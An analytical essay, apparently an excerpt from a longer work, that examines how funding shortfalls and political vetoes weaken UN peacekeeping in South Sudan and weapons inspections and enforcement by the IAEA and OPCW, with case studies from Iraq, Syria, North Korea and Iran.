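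The UN's own missions are funded by assessed contributions, the dues that every member state must pay. In 2026 they were short about $2.07 billion, nearly 40 per cent of the $5.26 billion peacekeeping budget, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* (2026). The two largest contributors caused most of the shortage. Laetitia Bader of Human Rights Watch wrote in an April 2026 commentary carried by allAfrica that the United States had withheld most of its contributions and that China had paid late. The UN can lend money between missions and draw on a reserve fund to help with late payments, but these measures don't replace contributions that are never paid.

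Both countries are permanent members of the Security Council, so they help set the tasks that go undone when they don't pay. The Council did not vote for the cuts that followed, and missions kept their mandates without the means to carry them out. The UN also delays reimbursing troop-contributing countries for their equipment and, in worse cases, for their soldiers, which gives those countries a reason to send less next time.

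In October 2025 the Secretary-General ordered every mission to cut its spending by 15 per cent of its annual budget. Mishra explains in *Funding crisis forces deep cuts to UN peacekeeping missions* that this meant losing about 25 per cent of personnel, because the missions had so little time to make the savings. If costs fall in proportion to staff, a 25 per cent cut takes about seven months to save 15 per cent of a year's budget, while a cut spread over the whole year would only need to be 15 per cent. Late or unpredictable payments can therefore force missions to lose more peacekeepers than the size of the shortfall suggests.

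Bader reported that UNMISS, the mission in South Sudan, shrank from about 13,000 troops to 9,000 within a few months and closed about ten locations. By February it had cut its protection patrols by 40 per cent, more than the 31 per cent drop in troops. That month its police commissioner told the Security Council that the mission had also lost flying hours, fuel and transport, according to the United Nations' *Effective Policing Central to Peacekeeping amid Liquidity Crisis*. Fixed duties such as guarding bases could widen the gap further. If a base of 100 soldiers needs 40 to guard it, losing 31 leaves 29 for patrols instead of 60, a drop of more than half. Closing some bases avoids this problem at the remaining ones, but removes the mission's local presence wherever a base closes.

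The patrols that remained were longer and left soldiers slower to respond to trouble nearby. Peacekeepers told Bader that they were now "blind" in whole stretches of the country, and the mission cancelled at least 40 trips to monitor human rights. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN's head of peacekeeping, told the Security Council that closed bases and reduced air support were weakening early warning across his missions, as allAfrica reported in April. In the deterrence condition, the cuts lowered both p and b, and slower reactions lowered r.

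When the Security Council lowered UNMISS's troop ceiling to 12,000 in April 2026, the mission already had fewer soldiers than that. The lower ceiling limited future deployments, but a funding shortfall had already caused the larger cut.

On 6 March South Sudan's government ordered civilians and UNMISS to leave the town of Akobo before its forces attacked. The mission refused, but within weeks it was closing its base there because it could not afford to stay. Some 200,000 people who had fled the area would have had no peacekeepers nearby if they returned. A government that wants a mission gone learns from this that it may only need to wait for the mission's money to run out.

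### The attack on Abiemnhom

Attackers had already struck the area around UNMISS's small base at Abiemnhom in April 2025, when about 80 peacekeepers were there. In February 2026, several young men from neighbouring Mayom County were killed, and the authorities did not resolve the killings. Tensions were high by mid-February, and survivors later said people knew that men in Mayom were gathering weapons and fighters.

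Amnesty International found that the South Sudanese authorities and UNMISS knew two weeks or so in advance that an attack was likely. A mission spokesperson said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that UNMISS had repeatedly asked the national army to send more forces. When violence escalated 48 hours before the attack, about 1,000 people came to the base for protection. The mission did not reinforce the roughly three dozen peacekeepers there.

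Early on 1 March, between 1,000 and 1,500 armed men attacked the town. Government forces and armed residents fought back but lost. Over about four hours, the attackers shot people in their homes and as they ran, burned the market and ransacked part of the hospital. Satellite images show more than 230 destroyed structures. South Sudanese authorities counted at least 213 dead: 130 residents, 76 members of the security forces and seven foreign nationals.

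Mongolian peacekeepers immediately opened the gates of the base and treated dozens of injured people, according to UNMISS (2026). In March, the mission put the number of people who sheltered in its protected area at more than 1,000, according to The Rio Times' *Amnesty Faults UN, South Sudan on 200 Deaths* (2026). It later gave a figure of roughly 2,500, though the two figures may refer to different moments. Amnesty also documented seven killings outside the rear gates, some right at the gate. A local leader said that when people ran towards the base that morning, the attackers blocked their way.

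Afterwards UNMISS sent 40 more police. Amnesty's researchers visited on 28 March and found only a handful of people in the town. UN News' *South Sudan* (2026) reported that the head of the mission told the Security Council in April that UNMISS could not afford to stay in Abiemnhom or Akobo long term. The mission later deferred its plan to close the Abiemnhom base.

Amnesty accused UNMISS in a November 2026 report of failing to take every preventive measure available to it. Its main example was the 40 police, whom it argued the mission could have sent earlier, given two weeks' notice and the precedent of the 2025 attack. It also argued that lives were lost because both UNMISS and the government failed to do more. It asked for an independent review of the mission's conduct, with published findings.

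The mission replied that it had done its best despite budget cuts and reduced personnel, concentrating on protecting the people inside its base rather than spreading its soldiers across tasks they could not safely carry out at the same time. This is a reasonable account of what three dozen soldiers could do against more than 1,000 attackers, but it does not answer Amnesty's main question, about the two weeks before the attack. The spokesperson did not explicitly say why the police came after the attack.

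The police arrived afterwards, so UNMISS had them somewhere, but they may not have been idle. Other towns had warnings too, and moving 40 officers by air would have used scarce flying hours. The officers would probably not have deterred attackers who were willing to fight a government force that lost 76 people. But the officers might have held the ground outside the rear gates or kept a route to the base open, and either could have saved some of the people who died trying to reach it. Amnesty's criticism holds even if UNMISS could not have sent enough reinforcements to prevent the massacre.

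### What the attackers responded to

The missions' weakness alone explains little about when these attacks happened. Srebrenica was almost indefensible from 1993, but the Serbs did not overrun it until 1995, after they had taken hostages and seized an observation post without serious consequences. Other things had also changed, including the Serbs' need for troops on other fronts. But there is evidence that they enlarged their aims during the attack, which makes Srebrenica the best example among these cases of attackers reacting to the lack of a response.

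Rwanda's extremists also reacted to a weakness, which they saw in governments. They expected that killing a few Belgian peacekeepers would make Belgium withdraw, perhaps because the United States had decided to leave Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu a few months earlier. Belgium did withdraw, which removed the peacekeepers who might have interfered. But the extremists had prepared for mass killing while UNAMIR was still at full strength, and a mission with its mandate probably would not have deterred them.

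At Abiemnhom a feud seems to have mattered more than the size of the garrison. Amnesty thinks that unresolved killings may have triggered the attack and that impunity for an earlier attack fuelled it. Nobody has shown that the attackers knew about the UN's budget or the number of soldiers at the base. If the fall from 80 peacekeepers to three dozen had been decisive, the attack of April 2025 would be hard to explain, because the base then had about twice as many peacekeepers. Impunity is a better explanation for both attacks. But punishing the first attackers was up to the South Sudanese police and courts, which even a fully funded UNMISS could not have replaced.

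Haiti provides the weakest evidence of the four because the gangs were growing before the Kenyan-led force arrived and kept growing afterwards. They may have noticed that the force could not arrest them, or they may have continued a campaign that was already working.

The cases are more consistent about what happened close to the peacekeepers. The refugees at the Kigali school stayed alive while the Belgian soldiers were there. At Abiemnhom, people inside the gates survived, while others died just outside. Serb infantry near Srebrenica fell back for a night when the Dutch fired over their heads. This supports the view that soldiers can deter an attack they could not defeat, because killing them has political consequences. But the protection covers only a small area, and Rwanda shows that it fails when attackers want the peacekeepers' governments to react.

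### Why these cases give no failure rate

Governments and human rights groups investigate massacres but rarely investigate a quiet month at a small base, so their inquiries cover almost no missions that were too small and succeeded anyway. Suppose 100 bases are badly undermanned and four of them suffer a massacre. Being undermanned quadruples the risk if only one in 100 well-manned bases suffers a massacre, but makes no difference if four in 100 do. In both cases, the reports on the four massacres at undermanned bases would describe the same troop shortages and unanswered calls for help.

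Warnings create a similar problem, because a report of armed men gathering two weeks before a massacre looks decisive afterwards, even if the mission had received dozens like it that came to nothing. If 50 towns each produce one such report in a year and two of them are then attacked, the chance of an attack after any one report is 4 per cent. That risk might still justify sending 40 police to a town, but a mission with only 40 to spare could not send them to all 50. To judge whether UNMISS ignored an exceptional danger at Abiemnhom, a reviewer would need to see the other warnings it received in the same weeks.

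The cuts in South Sudan may eventually let researchers measure the effect of a budget cut better than existing studies have. UNMISS closed about ten locations within months because it ran out of money, while other bases stayed open under the same government and in the same war. Researchers could track violence around both groups. The comparison would still need care, because commanders presumably tried to close the bases they thought they could best do without. Violence may also appear to fall around the closed bases because fewer people are there to record it.

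## Nuclear inspectors on a fixed budget

When UNMISS closed bases to save money, nobody could calculate how much each closure raised the risk of an attack. The IAEA can make that kind of calculation about its inspections, at least where a state has declared its nuclear material. Its safeguards combine accounting, inspections and surveillance to verify that states do not divert this material to weapons. The agency's budget has barely kept up with prices for most of four decades, while the amount of material it monitors has grown.

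### How checks become a detection probability

Safeguards start with a plant operator's records of how much uranium or plutonium was in stock, how much arrived and how much left. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the closing stock, and inspectors compare the records with measurements of the material.

The agency sets goals for how large a loss of nuclear material it should be able to detect, and how soon. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its timeliness goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. The traditional goals are one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and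 a year for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they take random samples. Imagine a store of 100 canisters, each holding 1.6 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants one significant quantity must empty five of them and leave dummies in their place. If inspectors check 20 canisters at random, the first dummy escapes with probability 80/100, the second with probability 79/99, and so on. The chance of finding at least one dummy is therefore

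1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) = 0.68

With 10 checks, the chance of detection falls to 0.42, and with 40 it rises to 0.93. The first 10 checks therefore add 42 percentage points, the next 10 add 26, and the 20 after that add only 25.

This assumes that inspectors recognise every dummy they check. If their instruments recognise only half, 20 checks give a detection probability of 0.41, so poor equipment reduces detection about as much as halving the number of checks. Detection also depends on the size of the canisters. If each held 8 kilograms, the state would need to empty only one, and 20 checks would find it 20 per cent of the time.

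A growing stock lowers the chance of detection, as a budget cut does. A significant quantity stays at 8 kilograms however much plutonium a country owns, so five dummies are still enough in a store of 200 canisters. Checking 20 of those canisters finds at least one dummy with probability 0.41. Inspectors have to check about twice as many canisters as before to keep the same chance of detection.

If the backers punish half of all proven diversions, cutting checks from 20 to 10 in the store of 100 canisters lowers the chance of punishment from 0.34 to 0.21. This weakens deterrence only for a state whose threshold is between those two figures.

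Inspectors also have to choose between checking thoroughly and checking often. Forty checks once a year have a 0.93 chance of finding the dummies, but possibly many months after the plutonium has gone. Ten random checks every quarter take the same number of measurements and have a 0.88 chance of finding dummies that stay in place for four visits, but only a 0.42 chance of finding them at the first. Even quarterly visits are too infrequent for plutonium that a state could turn into metal within weeks, which is why the goal for unused plutonium is detection within one month.

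Sampling works best for items that inspectors can count. In a plant that dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium, the material flows through pipes and tanks, and every measurement has some error. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard error is 1 per cent, the annual balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A loss would have to be about 260 kilograms for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. More frequent balances help, but these plants are very expensive to inspect because the agency also has to keep people there and install its own instruments.

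### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Inspectors use seals to avoid repeating measurements. After they measure and seal a canister, an intact seal at the next visit indicates that nobody has opened it, and checking the seal takes minutes. Cameras serve a similar purpose in reactor halls and spent fuel ponds. The agency calls the result continuity of knowledge. If a camera fails for long enough or someone breaks a seal, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

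Remote monitoring also saves travel. The equipment transmits images and seal data to the agency's offices, where one analyst can review several plants. If each visit takes two inspectors a week, and cameras reduce visits to a plant from twelve a year to four, the agency gains 16 weeks of inspector time per plant each year. Inspectors still have to service the equipment, and it records nothing outside the rooms where it is installed. A state can also disconnect it, though the disconnection would itself be a warning sign.

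Inspectors can get more out of each remaining visit by not announcing it. Suppose a plant needs 30 days to divert material and hide the evidence, and inspectors come four times a year. If they announce the dates, the operator can divert material between visits without risk. If they arrive on four random days, the chance that at least one visit falls within the 30 days is about 29 per cent. Most of the cost is the same under both schedules.

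At some plants that make low-enriched fuel, operators must send the agency details of each batch before they learn whether inspectors are coming, so they cannot choose to report accurately only when they know they will be inspected. This system needs cooperation, because a visit is no longer a surprise if inspectors have to wait a week for a visa or an escort.

The agency has also reduced routine inspections in states where it found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in a broader review. This frees inspectors for harder cases, but it makes detection in those states depend more on the review being right.

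### A flat budget and late dues

The IAEA's regular budget, like the UN's peacekeeping budget, consists of assessed contributions. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) traces the budget's limits to the Geneva Group, an alliance of major Western contributors. In the 1980s this group began to insist on zero real growth across the UN system, which allowed budgets to rise only with inflation. The policy later became zero nominal growth, under which budgets stay flat and inflation reduces their real value every year. Safeguards received a significant increase in the mid-2000s, but that was an exception.

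The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but the member states agreed on zero nominal growth. According to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), this cut the proposed budget by €51.0 million over the two years, assuming that prices rise by 3.8 per cent a year. The secretariat found €4.4 million in efficiencies, less than a tenth of the cut. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, and nuclear verification gets €171.4 million a year. At the assumed rate of inflation, the verification money for 2027 will buy what about €159 million bought in 2025.

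Meanwhile, the inspectors' work has grown. The IAEA described the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards as a record. Its annual figures for material rose from roughly 190,000 significant quantities in the mid-2010s to more than 220,000 in the early 2020s, while the number of facilities and other locations rose from about 1,250 to more than 1,300. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reports estimates that nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060.

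Carlson and Tilemann write that about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field activities a year. The 800 probably includes analysts, technicians and other safeguards staff, and the number who regularly travel as inspectors is more likely a few hundred. The verification budget works out to about €57,000 per field activity, including the supporting laboratories and analysis.

If prices kept rising by 3.8 per cent a year, the budget stayed flat and the amount of material grew by 2 per cent a year, real spending per significant quantity would fall by a quarter in five years. Detection would probably fall by less, because much of the additional material is spent fuel, which needs little attention once it is in sealed storage, and cameras have made each inspector more productive. But efficiency would have to improve every year just to offset inflation.

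Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. For 2026 the agency listed €159.4 million of operational work, across all its programmes, that the regular budget did not cover and that it would seek other money to fund. That is equal to more than a third of its operational budget. To protect inspectors' independence, the agency does not pay their salaries from voluntary contributions. Donors can pay for better cameras or a laboratory, which raises the chance that an inspection finds a violation, but the number of inspectors depends on the regular budget. Carlson and Tilemann also warn that voluntary funding can give donors disproportionate influence over what the agency does.

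The agency also depends on members paying their share of the approved budget. In 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board of Governors that he did not know if he could pay salaries in a month's time (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). Payments recovered in 2024, but the EU (2025) reported another serious cash shortage that November. In May 2026 the EU (2026) attributed repeated cash shortages to outstanding and late payments.

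In June Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Most members owe little, so which members pay late matters more than how many do. Carlson and Tilemann name the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the budget and have increasingly paid late. If those two paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, the agency would run out of money about 20 July, assuming it spent its annual budget at an even rate.

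The agency kept operating after August. It held its General Conference in September, and Grossi was still reporting to the Board on Iran in November. It is unclear how the agency covered the gap, though late payments may have arrived or managers may have postponed work. On 9 September, Carlson and Tilemann called the crisis ongoing. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) discussed US limits on money for two leading nonproliferation bodies that the State Department had credited with advancing American security.

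The OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons, shows what can happen when a reserve runs out. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget and had already spent an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Its head said it would pause operational activities in December, which could interrupt its work in Syria, where inspectors have found large undeclared stocks since the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

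The IAEA's secretariat wants to enlarge the agency's reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports the increase. The reserve would then hold about €37 million, enough for only one month's spending.

The only sanction for members that pay late is the loss of voting rights, which applies once they are more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent prolonged default, but a large contributor can still pay many months late every year and keep its vote.

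This evidence doesn't show that the shortage has reduced inspections. Safeguards agreements create legal obligations, so managers would probably cut training, conference travel and new equipment first. But a government that reads in June that the money will last only until August can plan for a period of reduced inspection, even if the payments arrive in July.

### What inspectors could not see in Iraq

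The agency's best-known failure, in Iraq, had little to do with its budget. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections of its declared material. In the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq secretly spent enormous sums on enriching uranium, mainly with large electromagnets. It did some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited, and built production plants elsewhere. The agency learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers.

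Doubling the number of visits before the war would have doubled the chance of catching a diversion of declared fuel between any two dates, but the chance of finding the enrichment programme would have stayed close to zero, because routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The agency assigned inspections largely by the amount and type of material in each country, rather than concentrating on suspicious states, so Canada, Japan and West Germany, with their big civilian industries, took up more than half of the work. More money under the same rules would mostly have bought more inspections in those three countries.

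The agency missed Iraq's hidden programme partly because it lacked legal access, but it also lacked information and the confidence to confront a member state. Iraq's safeguards agreement allowed it to request a special inspection at an undeclared location if it had reason to doubt that Iraq's information was complete. The agency had never used this power to search for a hidden programme. To do so, it would have needed to know where to look, and it had no routine access to satellite images or foreign intelligence. Better intelligence might not have been enough, since Western services with far larger budgets also missed the electromagnetic programme.

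The Board's main response was the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states may add to their existing safeguards. It approved the model text in 1997, and more than 140 states have since brought a protocol into force. These states must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit many more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. With that right, inspectors in the 1980s could have asked to see the buildings next door at Tuwaitha. Under the protocol, inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium.

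Each new right costs money to use. Suppose the protocol opens 200 more locations in a country and the agency can afford to visit 10 of them a year. If it chooses at random, a hidden workshop at one of them has a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any given year. Satellite images and trade records could raise that chance considerably, but the agency would need analysts to read them. Before 1991, a lack of legal access and information limited the agency most. In states that apply the protocol, money now limits it much more than it did then.

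Where a government or a war keeps inspectors out, lack of access still limits their work, even if every member pays on time. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that for almost a year inspectors had been unable to visit the Iranian nuclear facilities attacked in June 2025 or verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### What a clean record can show

Inspectors have detected very few diversions from declared stocks, and governments that wanted weapons have mostly tried to make material in secret. Iraq owned highly enriched reactor fuel with enough uranium for roughly one bomb, yet it left that fuel alone for most of the 1980s and built an enrichment industry at great expense. If Iraq had expected inspectors to miss a diversion, using the fuel would have been a cheaper first step. This is evidence that safeguards made declared material unattractive, though Iraq also wanted several weapons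 and would have needed its own plants to produce them.

Iraq's later conduct weakens the case. In 1995 it disclosed that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to extract uranium from the safeguarded fuel for a single bomb. The plan depended on finishing before the inspectors returned. Allied bombing interrupted it in January 1991, before they could discover it. Safeguards may have deterred Iraq while it had time for the secret route, and stopped doing so once the government expected a war and needed a weapon within months.

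The general record is harder to interpret. When inspectors find nothing, the state may have considered cheating and decided against it, or it may have cheated successfully. More often, it probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so there was nothing to deter. Counting all of the roughly 180 states under safeguards as successes would greatly exaggerate what the inspectors achieve.

A better-funded inspectorate can at least make undetected cheating a less likely explanation for a clean record. Suppose two states store 100 canisters each, and there is an even chance that each has emptied five and an even chance that neither has emptied any. If inspectors check 20 canisters in each store and find nothing, the probability that the states cheated falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If they check only 10 in each, it falls to about 25 per cent. Cutting the number of checks therefore makes a clean record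 less reliable as well as lowering the chance of catching a cheat. Inspectors cannot tell from either figure whether an honest state was deterred or had no interest in cheating.

The agency does not draw the same conclusion every time it finds nothing. For a state without an Additional Protocol, it normally reports only on whether declared material has stayed in peaceful use. It draws the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, only where a protocol is in force and its evaluation has found no sign of undeclared activity. It can also decline to reach a conclusion. According to the EU, it did so for 2025 on material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. In November 2026, the Iranian news agency Mehr reported, Grossi repeated that without information and access the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing.

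Researchers need evidence from inside governments to tell whether a state was deterred or was never interested in a weapon. Iraq's disclosures provide some, because they show officials planning around a known inspection schedule. Such records usually become available only after a defeat or a change of government, and they mostly concern states that tried to build a weapon. A government that considered a diversion and dropped the idea because of the inspectors has little reason to publish the records.

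## What followed when inspectors found violations

When inspectors find a violation, other people decide what happens next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the violation than he will lose from its consequences. He made the argument famous a year later in a magazine article about what comes after detection.

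The simplest response to cheating is to restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé thought this would deter poorly, because a violator who escapes detection gains and one who is caught is no worse off than before, which makes L zero in the deterrence condition. He put more hope in harsher punishment, such as rearming beyond that balance. But this costs the injured country money and risks an arms race, so a violator may doubt that it will happen. Iklé warned that a violator might hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

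Iklé was writing mainly about a nuclear test ban between a few powers that felt threatened by each other. Roberts points out that most parties to a worldwide treaty are in little danger from any one violation. Middle Eastern governments showed limited interest in North Korea's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. The few states that want to act need votes from many states that care little and some that would rather protect the violator.

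### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept trade sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA handled nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest with perhaps two hundred people at a time, many of them lent by governments. UNSCOM's inspectors could go almost anywhere, and the United States and its allies had just shown that they would use force against Iraq.

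Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks that were carrying away enrichment equipment. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons and kept poor records of this. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also discovered that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological weapons.

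By then the backers disagreed about what Iraq should get in return. Russia, France and China wanted to recognise its progress and ease the sanctions. American officials said publicly that sanctions should stay as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, which gave him less reason to cooperate. The deterrence condition assumes that a state loses nothing by complying. If a complying state still expects punishment with probability f, the threshold rises from g / (g + L) to

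(g + fL) / (g + L)

Suppose a state gains 1 from an unpunished violation and loses 9 if it is punished. If compliance is safe, the threshold probability of punishment for deterring a violation is 0.10. The threshold rises to 0.55 if a complying state has an even chance of being punished anyway, and to 1 if the state is certain to be punished even if it complies.

In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return. The press soon reported that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on the Iraqi leadership. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees. Russia, France and China abstained, and Iraq kept the new body out for almost three years. Iraq agreed to admit inspectors in November 2002,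 when the Council unanimously demanded access and American troops were gathering nearby.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. *Lessons from Across WMD-Related Regimes* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) notes that the United States relied on its own assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme instead of the IAEA's. The United States invaded in March 2003. An American-led team of more than 1,000 people then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no active nuclear or biological weapons programme. The team found only scattered remnants of old chemical munitions.

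Small inspectorates had therefore done what the Council asked, helped greatly by Iraq's defeat in war, sanctions and bombing. Nobody can say how much each contributed. But the inspectors could not convince governments that already distrusted Iraq that the weapons were gone. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, so its records never accounted for all of them, and inspectors could not prove that the missing ones no longer existed. Saddam's interrogators also learned that he had wanted Iran to believe he might still have some.

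### Syria after the disarmament deal

A sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and by some estimates more than 1,400. The United States threatened to strike, then agreed a plan with Russia under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its arsenal. By the following June, Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. The United States could offer to call off its strikes, and Russia could put pressure on Syria, its ally.

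Syrian government forces then used chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria was allowed to keep but not to use as a weapon. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission that could say whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. The convention also allows members to demand a challenge inspection, but Revill and colleagues report that none did, because they feared the political risk and the damage to the procedure if it failed.

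In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW investigation with authority to assign blame. It found the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. It blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over the earlier findings. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal three times, and it closed.

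Some of the backers acted without the Council. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun and, with Britain and France, struck again in April 2018 after an attack on Douma. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several more attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. That was the heaviest penalty the OPCW had imposed, but it did little harm to a government fighting for survival.

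The most useful count of these attacks is *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute. They recorded 336 chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018, attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government, and found that about 90 per cent came after Ghouta. But the period after Ghouta was seven times as long as the period before, so the rate rose only from roughly four attacks a month to five. The deal seems to have removed most of the deadliest agents without making chemical attacks rarer.

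Few reliable reports of chemical use date from after the 2018 strikes, but the government may have stopped because it no longer needed chemical weapons, not because of the strikes. Douma surrendered at about the time of the attack there, and the government soon controlled most of the areas it had been bombing with chlorine.

### North Korea and the panel that lost its mandate

In 1992 the IAEA compared North Korea's first declaration with its own measurements and found signs of undeclared plutonium. It asked for a special inspection the next year, and North Korea refused. The United States negotiated a freeze on some of the country's nuclear activities in 1994. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to persuade the North Korean leadership. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and it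 tested a bomb in 2006.

The Council responded to that test with sanctions, and in 2009 it created a panel of experts to report on how well states enforced them. The panel never had more than eight members and could not carry out inspections inside North Korea. It worked from shipping data, company records and information from governments, but it still named a long list of ships, banks and firms that helped North Korea evade the sanctions. Many of these operated from China or Russia.

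The Security Council's response to North Korean violations weakened before its monitoring did. In May 2022 Russia and China for the first time vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. In March 2024, while the UN panel of experts was looking into reports that North Korea was arming Russia for its war in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted to renew it, and China abstained. The sanctions have no expiry date and remain in force, but the UN no longer has a panel of experts to report who violates them.

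Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, described how North Korea had supplied Russia with millions of artillery rounds and more than 11,000 troops. Its second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024. No single state can veto this group's work, and its members have good intelligence, so detection may not have become much worse.

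Its findings carry less authority, however. Iklé wanted evidence of a violation to look impartial, and all eleven states are American allies. Roberts says many governments stopped trusting American evidence after the United States accused the Soviet Union in the 1980s of spreading toxins known as "Yellow Rain" and could not prove it. He adds that governments sometimes find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it. They had less room to dispute a report from a UN panel.

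North Korea was already sending arms to Russia when the panel closed, so the closure did not cause that violation. If anything, the arms shipments gave Russia a reason to end the panel that was documenting them.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years and Iran had never adequately explained. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

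The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and later that month withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report that the news site Tabnak (2026) published. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

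Inspectors briefly regained some access. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran and the agency agreed procedures in Cairo in September 2025 for inspecting all declared sites, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

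Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, bringing six earlier resolutions back into force. Vetoes normally protect a violator, but the resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal let any party to the deal restore the old sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block only continued relief. Sanctions still depend on states to apply them, however, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that two permanent members reject the restoration (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

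A second war began on 28 February 2026, again with attacks on nuclear sites. In September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the Western sponsors said the Board had delayed this step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. Russia and China, which can veto Council resolutions, voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. After the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The inspectorate and the accused state were the same both times, but by 2026 Russia and China were no longer willing to let the Council punish Iran.

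Nobody has shown that the Board's finding caused the strikes of June 2025, and Israel must have prepared an operation of that size well in advance. The timing has still done damage. The agency published an unfavourable finding the day before the 2025 war and an unfavourable report of activity near bombed sites the day before the 2026 war, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports a statement in which 130 members of parliament called inspections a means of identifying targets. A government that believes this will expect inspection to raise its chance of being bombed whether or not it complies, which is a high value of f.

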